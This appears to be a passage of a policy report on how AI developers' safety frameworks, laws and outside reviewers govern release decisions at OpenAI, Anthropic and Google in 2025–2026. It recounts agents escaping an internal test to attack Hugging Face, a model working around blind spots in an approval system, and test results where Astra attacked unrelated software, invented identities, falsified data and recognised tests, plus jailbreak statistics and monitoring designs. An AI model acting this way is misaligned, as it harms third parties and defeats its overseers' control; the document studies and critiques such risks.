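| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Assess risks against stated criteria and send the results to the EU's AI Office | The developer first, but the European Commission can disagree |

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. This ban may be more useful, because it discourages executives from publishing a reassuring account of safeguards that staff have just broken. But a framework can lawfully give the chief executive the final decision, and a chief executive who makes that decision is following the framework. The fine is also small for a company that raised $122 billion in one funding round in March 2026.

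In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the Californian law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI denied this. The dispute was about whether the company had followed its own document, so the group would have had no case if OpenAI had written a weaker one, however dangerous the model was.

A bill passed by New York's legislature in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have judged the safeguards themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of California's law, and the rewrite dropped the prohibition. Developers had objected that "unreasonable" was too vague to plan around. That objection is fair, but their own frameworks use similarly vague terms, such as "acceptable" and "sufficiently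 minimize".

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and may go ahead with a model only if it meets them. For the riskiest models, they must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. These rules resemble the companies' own frameworks, but the Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model and, if it finds a serious risk, require further safeguards or have the model restricted or withdrawn.

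This is the closest any of these laws comes to an outside judgement of whether safeguards are sufficient, but it has a large gap. A developer can release a model without the Commission's approval, so the Commission would usually be acting after people had already started using it. The Commission gained these enforcement powers only in August 2026.

### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for these laws. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". In effect, California could clearly fine OpenAI for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, the less demanding of the two documents, but it is unclear whether it could do so for breaking the Preparedness Framework.

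Not For Private Gain calls the newer document "watered-down" and lists what it leaves out. Some of these complaints are weak. For example, it objects that OpenAI now says only that it "may" seek outside input, but the Preparedness Framework was hardly firmer.

Two omissions are more serious: the halt at the Critical level and most of the coverage of models that only OpenAI's staff use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

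OpenAI's lawyers have acted sensibly. When a state can fine a company for breaking its promises but cannot object to what it promises, the safest course is to promise less. OpenAI did widen the range of harms it covers. But a law of this kind needs a minimum standard, or developers will gradually learn to write frameworks they cannot violate.

Neither document describes the safety committee's power to stop a release as the attorneys general defined it. The Preparedness Framework predates the restructuring, and OpenAI had not revised it to match by September, so it was out of date on who could overrule Altman.

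### When Washington stepped in

The US government has overruled a developer more forcefully than any board or trust is known to have done. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) discusses these events alongside an executive order from the same month, which invites companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that the scheme is voluntary and creates no licensing requirement.

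The government's export-control power is real, but it is hard to treat as a check on whether safeguards are sufficient. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from the wrong foreign parties. The department did not have to find that Anthropic had misjudged its residual risk, and developers cannot look up the standard they would have to meet next time. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

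An official who can withdraw a model without stating reasons might stop a dangerous release that every internal check had missed, but might also block a safe one, or allow a dangerous one because the government favours the company. In this episode, the Commerce Department had two leading models off the market within days of deciding to act, which shows that outsiders can intervene at the speed of the industry, although developers often argue that they cannot.

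### The committee against the Trust

OpenAI's committee has much more power over a particular release than Anthropic's trustees do. In the test case of the Monday launch, if a worried OpenAI employee reached Kolter on Saturday, Kolter's committee could order a halt on Sunday, whatever reasons the chief executive gave. An Anthropic employee in the same position could reach Shah, whose fellow trustees could ask for an outside review, advise the board, or start replacing directors. Only replacing directors could force a delay, and probably not by Monday.

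OpenAI's nonprofit also has a stronger form of the Trust's main power, since it appoints all of the company's directors rather than most of them. If OpenAI took away the committee's powers, an attorney general could go to court, but no one is known to have a similar power to protect the Trust.

Anthropic's advantage is that its trustees do not sit on the company's board, while most members of OpenAI's committee sit on OpenAI's. Someone who believes that directors nearly always come to share management's view could reasonably prefer the Trust. But the trustees' independence matters less because they can only advise, and OpenAI's committee has asked for two delays and got them.

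A formal power to overrule executives may not hold the first time it is seriously used. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. Halting one model is a much smaller step than removing a chief executive, and staff who had asked for the delay would have little reason to revolt. The Trust's strongest power, replacing the board, is much closer to what OpenAI's directors tried in 2023.

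## OpenAI's release decisions, from the first High model to Astra

When OpenAI releases a major model, it publishes a system card, a report on the tests its staff ran and the safeguards they added. The cards are the best public record of how the company applies its Preparedness Framework. They contain many test results but very little about how SAG and the company's leaders weighed them. OpenAI concluded that every model with a card could be released.

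### The first High models

In June 2025 OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. By the end of the year it was routinely treating new models as High in biology. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, OpenAI reused the biological safeguards it had built for GPT-5. It judged that model very capable in cybersecurity but still below High, and expected a later model to cross the threshold soon.

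GPT-5.3-Codex, another coding model, followed in early February 2026. OpenAI wrote in the model's card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High in cybersecurity but would treat it as High. Sam Altman, however, publicly called it the first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). The safeguards included refusal training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced functions, and action against abusive accounts.

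OpenAI deserves some credit here, because it could have used the uncertain evidence to keep the model below the threshold.

### Who decides what the rule means

Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. Besides safeguards against misuse, the framework requires a model that is High in cybersecurity to have safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", because a model that is skilled at hacking and pursues its own aims could do damage inside the company. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have the misalignment safeguards in place.

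OpenAI replied that the model didn't need the safeguards, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. It read the framework as requiring them only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the card for GPT-5.3-Codex. It believed that the model lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including SAG, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

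The disputed phrase appears in OpenAI's framework, in the table column that describes the risk. The neighbouring column, which lists the required safeguards, doesn't mention autonomy. The Midas Project's reading is therefore more natural, since OpenAI would presumably have written autonomy into the requirement if it had meant it as a condition. A reader who considers the purpose of the safeguards might still accept OpenAI's interpretation, because a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to cause harm.

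Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, also thought the text was clear. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

OpenAI decided the question in its own favour in the same document that announced the model. The judgement that these safeguards were unnecessary came partly from SAG. Anthropic's arrangement has a similar weakness, because its Responsible Scaling Officer decides what unclear passages of its policy mean. California's attorney general, who enforces the state's AI safety law, was the outsider best placed to reach a different answer, but a representative would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

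### The argument returns in July

The safeguards at issue in February looked much more important after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased model. They reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI clearly had a model with long-range autonomy.

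In August, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). This shows that it is risky to make a safeguard depend on a model ability that the company cannot measure well. It doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, a different and weaker model.

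Critics also argued that the models had already reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Calvin, Johnston and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network each made a version of this argument in Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*. The models had found a previously unknown flaw, used it to reach the internet, and attacked a real company.

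Johnston acknowledged that a single break-in might not meet one of the two tests for Critical, which mentions flaws "of all severity levels". The other test, on new kinds of attack, is a closer fit.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold and instead pointed to its review of the incident, which involved outside advisers. On August 7, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, not Critical, but it gave no rating for the unreleased model. That month, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had "experienced total failures of its infrastructure and supervision".

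### Astra's pause and release

OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, but the attack did affect Astra's development. Much of the pause concerned reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra |
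| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that many other tasks remained paused |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release |
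| September 3 | Released Astra |

OpenAI's plan to delay Astra's release is the best evidence that the framework can change what the company does. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing the release of one of its own models over cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered the plan.

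OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The system scans a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. It pages staff about the most serious alerts, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

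But OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. Some training and testing continued in August under the stricter rules. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face attack, so the Critical threshold did not prompt it. Pachocki and his colleagues described the measures more broadly, and according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stressed that they were part of a general tightening of standards as its models improved.

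OpenAI's posts present the pauses and the restart as decisions by the company as a whole. They do not mention SAG or the board, so it isn't clear whether either asked for a pause or had to agree before the large run resumed.

### Did OpenAI write a Critical standard first?

OpenAI has promised to halt development at Critical until it has specified a Critical standard, and it appears not to have published one. The closest it has come is a short passage headed "Safeguards required for critical capabilities" in its September 1 post.

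In that passage, OpenAI names two dangers. People might use Astra to attack well-defended systems, so the safeguards must "robustly prevent" this. Astra might also take harmful actions that nobody asked for, so OpenAI needs a very high standard of alignment and must be able to detect and contain such actions rapidly. These are sensible aims, but OpenAI doesn't say how robust the safeguards must be or how rapidly it must detect and contain harmful actions. For models at High, the framework at least lists required security practices.

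The August 18 post is more specific about security. OpenAI had begun to require stronger isolation for any task that runs code written by a model, more barriers between risky work and the internet, and continuous simulated attacks on its defences. It held back tasks that did not comply. These requirements look like a security standard, though OpenAI never called them the Critical standard.

OpenAI could argue that it kept its promise. It did not have to publish the standard, and it says it restarted the large run only after new safety and security requirements were in place. It could add that it was not sure until about September 1 that Astra was Critical, so the duty to halt did not apply in August.

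That last argument is weak. In February OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it lacked definitive evidence either way. Uncertainty should also be enough to apply the rules for Critical, where a mistake could be much worse. To its credit, OpenAI did tighten its security on suspicion alone, but smaller-scale training continued, and the large run resumed four days before the company publicly described what a Critical model required.

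It is plausible that OpenAI followed the halt clause, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. If OpenAI had published the standard on August 7, or even on August 27, outsiders could have determined whether it did.

### The evidence behind the decision

There is strong evidence that Astra is dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company's experts gave Astra a web browser's source code, ordinary research tools and a goal, but were not allowed to offer it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it found new flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain privileges it should not have had, within 12 hours.

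The security company Irregular also found large gains. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited those results as a reason to avoid the Critical label, but it didn't.

The evidence that the safeguards work is harder to judge. The most prominent figure is the refusal rate on a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

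The improvement is probably real, but the comparison overstates it. OpenAI had AI attackers write the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to do badly. It took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist familiar attacks.

A refusal rate of 91.5% means that about one attack in twelve succeeded. At that rate, an attacker making eight independent attempts would have roughly even odds of succeeding at least once. The figure is a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed against the finished product, though, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI tested the model alone, without the separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous answers.

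The results for other models also make it clear that OpenAI does not rely on refusals alone:

| Model | Level in cybersecurity | Cyber jailbreaks refused | High-risk biology jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 59.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | High | 79.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 91.5% | 97.3% |

OpenAI treated all three models as High in biology and released them. GPT-5.6 Sol refused very few of the biology prompts, so OpenAI must have judged its other layers of protection sufficient. That may well have been correct, but it means OpenAI did not require a particular refusal rate. OpenAI gives an indicative threshold for each of its main biological capability tests, such as 31% on a set of virology questions, but no comparable threshold for refusals.

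OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks, partly by giving its attackers access to Astra's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies. Some of the jailbreaks they found got Astra to help write attacks. OpenAI added countermeasures, which it was still testing against new and adapted jailbreaks when it published the card.

OpenAI also relies heavily on limiting access. With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, compared with 92% for users of Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI has good reason to offer this version, since defenders need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first. But its safety depends heavily on whom OpenAI admits, so the company began with a limited set of organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported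 that the ordinary safeguards might also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

To test for the danger that Astra might act on its own, OpenAI set very difficult hacking tasks and placed a tempting but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 internal OpenAI coding tasks, monitoring software flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by its predecessor. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's warnings about these tests and wrote that an absence of failures did not establish that Astra would behave reliably elsewhere.

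### What the outsiders assessed

OpenAI involved more outsiders in Astra's release than its framework requires. They examined different parts of the problem, as OpenAI describes their work in the card:

| Tester | What it examined | Main result | Outside its reported work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Hacking ability | Large gains, but no success against fully hardened targets | Whether safeguards prevent misuse |
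| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Biological ability and refusals | Astra refused 82.9% of requests it should refuse, against 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber safeguards |
| Four private red-teaming firms | Jailbreaks | None that met OpenAI's criteria for severity | Whether Astra acts without permission |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unauthorised attacks and sabotage of safety research, in simulations | Some unauthorised attacks, no sabotage | Resistance to jailbreaks |
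| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test | Safeguards against misuse |

The four firms, which OpenAI does not name, provide the best outside evidence about cyber misuse. Unlike ordinary attackers, they could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, yet they found no jailbreak that OpenAI considered serious. OpenAI counted a jailbreak as serious only if it unlocked a significant amount of forbidden help without making the model much worse at the task. The test is reasonable, but OpenAI chose it, and the card does not describe the jailbreaks that did not meet it.

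SecureBio found that Astra gave some kind of answer to about one in six of the requests it should have refused. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio had noted that such answers vary widely in how dangerous they are. SecureBio also saw the first answer to receive full marks on a test of evading the screening of biological materials, but its reviewers doubted that the method would be practical.

The UK AI Security Institute's findings should have worried OpenAI most, because they concern one of the two dangers OpenAI had said a Critical model's safeguards must cover. The institute simulated a hard hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise and attacked unrelated software projects, writing malicious code for them and sometimes inventing identities to win their developers' trust. When the instructions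 ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs.

The institute could not tell how far Astra behaved this way because it suspected that the setting was simulated. If Astra did suspect this, it might be more careful with real systems. But the institute pointed out that other developers' models had attacked real systems after mistaking them for simulations. OpenAI's own test of a forbidden target had found no attacks, so the institute found something that OpenAI's staff had missed.

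OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it does.

Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra. At the two highest reasoning settings Apollo reported, 41% to 51% of samples included a remark that the model might be in a test. Given the short testing time and the frequency of these remarks, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

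OpenAI does not say that any of these organisations reviewed its full Safeguards Report or judged whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The UK institute's findings did not oblige OpenAI to delay the release or explain publicly why it went ahead despite them.

### One sentence on the decision

OpenAI describes who approved the release in a single sentence of the card. It writes that the internal Safeguards Report informed "our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination that these safeguards are ...".

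This confirms that SAG made a recommendation before the launch, as it is meant to under the framework. But OpenAI does not say what the recommendation was. SAG presumably favoured release, perhaps with conditions, but the sentence would also be true if the group had asked for another month and the company's leaders had refused. OpenAI also doesn't say who made the determination, whether anyone dissented, or whether the board's committee reviewed the decision.

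Outsiders had little chance to object before Astra's release. OpenAI announced on September 1 that the safeguards were sufficient, and published the full evidence on September 3, the day it released Astra. Invited testers had seen parts of the evidence earlier, but other researchers could not examine the argument until Astra was on sale.

The decision may still have been right. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, labelled the model Critical despite some mixed evidence, and published results that made the company look bad. But there is no public sign that SAG and the chief executive disagreed, so the decision doesn't show what happens when they do.

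### Has anyone said no?

There is no publicly known case of SAG or the board permanently blocking a release, or of OpenAI's leaders overruling SAG. Zico Kolter said under oath in May that the board committee had requested two delays. Both came before his testimony, so they cannot include Astra's.

The closest published example is a pause in internal use. OpenAI suspended its staff's access to a new model built for long tasks after incidents in which the model found blind spots in an approval system and worked around them. The company wrote new tests based on those failures and rebuilt the safeguards to examine whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. Somebody at OpenAI was evidently willing to stop a model already in use. But pausing internal use is an easier decision than refusing a release, because it does not disappoint customers or let a competitor launch first.

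System cards are also unlikely to reveal refusals, because OpenAI publishes them for models it releases and would probably never publish one for a model that SAG had stopped for good. The lack of known refusals could mean that SAG works well and staff fix problems before the final meeting, but it could equally mean that SAG recommends what the company's leaders want.

OpenAI could help outsiders tell these apart by stating in each card whether SAG recommended release, what conditions it set, and whether any member disagreed, none of which would be useful to an attacker.

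### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI in protest a month after Astra's release. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted the kind of rigour found in nuclear power plants.

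Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*). He gave the Hugging Face breach as an example. He repeated in a radio interview that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

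OpenAI answered that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. That is true, judging by the difference between Astra's safeguards and GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the reply doesn't address the complaint about speed, because a company can add safeguards with every launch and still leave its staff too little time to find out whether they work.

The Astra release supports both sides to some extent. OpenAI held back its largest training run for weeks at considerable cost. A company that cared only about its next launch would not have done that. But Apollo had three days, the UK institute reported that limited time had made its work on monitoring less thorough, and OpenAI was still testing its responses to newly found jailbreaks when Astra went on sale. Trial and error is a reasonable way to improve a product when the errors are small and reversible, but it is much harder to defend for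 a model that OpenAI itself places at Critical.

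## Release decisions at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Anthropic has published much more of the reasoning behind its release decisions than Google DeepMind has, and it has let METR judge that reasoning several times. But METR published each review after the models were in use, so none could have stopped a launch. Google publishes test results and its own conclusions. It does not appear to have named anyone who approved a safety case for a Gemini model.

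### Gemini's early warnings

According to the documents Google has published on models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, several models reached an alert threshold but none reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL). In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google said the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, had reached the alert threshold for help with weapons.

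Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes what Google calls an exploratory approach to misalignment. Google concluded that the model was safe to deploy. The next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was again close to Google's Critical Capability Level for cybersecurity. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's own document, reports that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the level itself, and that Google was keeping its safeguards active.

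Google requires a safety case only at a CCL, so the public record contains no example of its governance function approving one. The function may have worked well in private, or it may never have faced a hard decision because Google's staff concluded each time that the model was just below a CCL.

Less information is public about Gemini 4. In July 2026 Google DeepMind listed only one safety report on its website, the one for Gemini 3 Pro, and it does not appear to have published a comparable report for Gemini 4. In September Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon to a limited group, which suggests that somebody judged a general release too risky. It is unclear who made that judgment or whether the model had reached a CCL.

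### The late documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document in which it summarises a model's tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that Google would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release. Outside researchers complained that it was late and sparse.

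In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it made in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was keeping those promises and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

Both of Google's answers may be true, but they don't resolve the complaint. Anyone with a Google account could use the "experimental" model within days of its release, so the label described Google's plans for the model and had little to do with its risk. Testing also does little for outsiders who cannot see the results until weeks later.

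Reporting improved with Gemini 3. Google says it released its report on the model at launch and that the report explained why the company "ultimately deemed it safe to deploy". Readers could compare these reasons with the framework soon after the decision. Without a similar report for Gemini 4, it is hard to say that the improvement has lasted.

Google has also allowed an outside assessment of the AI agents its employees use. Along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, it took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk that agents working inside a developer might start operating without permission. METR drew its own conclusions rather than only reporting test scores, but it did not review Google's case for releasing any particular Gemini model.

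### Anthropic's protections and the gap in them

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, which are meant to keep a model from helping with weapons, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic called this a precaution. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need the protections, but the model's scores had improved so much that the company could no longer rule that out. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.3-Codex nine months later.

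Anthropic pays outside contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers. Until April 2026, the classifiers that block biological weapons material had never run on any of this traffic, which left a large gap in the protections. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had this access. Their employers had vetted them, but in many cases too loosely to stop even an amateur. The same setting turned off both the classifiers and logging, so nobody at Anthropic saw a record of what the classifiers would have caught.

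When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude search the old conversations. Most of the 1,197 transcripts Claude marked as high risk came from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but that other problems of this kind were now more likely to exist.

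Anthropic's executives judged the safeguards adequate in the February 2026 Risk Report without considering the contractors' platforms. In August the company revised its February rating for known biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low". An outside reviewer could have asked which routes to the model the classifiers covered, but METR, the reviewer Anthropic had chosen, looked only at the part of the report on automated research.

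### What METR made of Anthropic's arguments

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning at least five times, starting with a trial in October 2025. In a report for Anthropic, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging people's work was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. METR endorsed the risk rating but had doubts about some of the arguments. Anthropic published METR's review along with an internal one by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger.

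In March 2026 METR reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6. It saw the unredacted text and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It disagreed with Anthropic about how much the company's alignment tests could prove, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR published reviews of both versions.

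METR's next review, its most critical, examined Anthropic's claim in the February Risk Report that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. Most of Anthropic's tests were no longer informative because they had become too easy for the model, so the claim depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

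METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with this survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 2% and one who put it at 45% would have chosen the same answer. The survey's title and wording also hinted at the answer the company expected.

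Five of the 16 employees nevertheless gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never said this. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but noted that employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic was expected to correct the sentence about the result.

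METR also rejected a step in Anthropic's argument, that a model unable to fully automate AI research would pose little risk of this kind. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because its own tests supported it and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a field of science. METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" if it had only the evidence in the original report. In March it had also written that it would have been less confident without several weeks of uneventful public use.

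Evidence from public use exists only after a release. If METR had been asked to approve Opus 4.6 just before its launch, it would have had only the survey and any tests of its own that it had been given time to run. By its own account, it would probably have asked for much more information before agreeing, which would have delayed the launch. Its agreement in May is good evidence that Anthropic was right about the risk, but rather weak evidence that Anthropic had enough reason to be confident when it released the model.

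### Better terms, and a dispute about a threshold

The terms on which METR works have changed since then:

| Review published in 2026 | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| May, on automated research | The report, a non-public supplement and answers to questions | Redact sensitive information or veto publication |
| October, on misalignment | The internal Risk Report only | Redact any part or veto publication |
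| November, on automated research | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information, with METR free to disclose that it had |

Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything in the May and October reviews. But a reviewer who knows about a veto has a reason to soften the text in advance, even if the veto is never used. METR said in May that it wanted to get rid of such vetoes. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their October review relatively lightweight. They expect different terms in future, following Anthropic's announcement about independent evaluators.

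The November review had the best access and produced the most consequential disagreement. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's promises to delay, and its duty to obtain an external review, apply only once the company concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research. A disagreement about whether a model has crossed the threshold can therefore matter more than one about the level of risk. METR could say that a model had plausibly crossed it, but its opinion did not trigger anything. By the time METR published, Anthropic had released several newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

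Preparing to show transcripts to METR led Anthropic to examine its own records more closely, an unplanned benefit that did not depend on METR having any authority. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests, and had found three. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

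### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic's clearest delay of a release was over a danger for which its policy has no threshold. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected defenders (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*). Anthropic also kept its successor, Mythos 5, off general release until it had built safeguards for a public version called Fable 5. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5's classifiers block a wider range of requests, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

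The Responsible Scaling Policy sets no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so it did not require Anthropic to hold back its most advanced models. Anthropic did so anyway, at some cost to its sales. This is good evidence about the current executives' judgement, but outsiders can infer little from it about the strength of the check on them. A less cautious chief executive could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaching a threshold. Anthropic has not disclosed whether the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust pressed for the restriction.

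At the time, Anthropic rated the risk from a misaligned Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It admitted errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models. It did not treat those errors as a reason to withhold the model from the defenders.

Anthropic's change to its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons is harder to defend. Until May 2026, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" people who might build such weapons. Anthropic then revised it to cover models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, explaining that the new wording better tracked the threat it was worried about. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that its models may significantly help people who might build these weapons but do not meet the new threshold,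 The Next Web reported.

Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to conclude that its models had crossed the threshold. The company may be right that the real danger is a model that can replace an expert, rather than one that provides an expert's help. It also gave Fable 5 expanded biological safeguards, so the change does not seem to have left the model unprotected. But Anthropic changed the wording within weeks of releasing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and an outsider cannot tell whether it would have done so without a launch approaching.

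Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects leading developers to rewrite a threshold or get around it when a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. He also expects them to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made mostly good release decisions on this basis. He would still like them to honour a threshold when it seems not to matter, because a company in a hurry can always find a reason to make an exception.

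### The August report and the argument behind it

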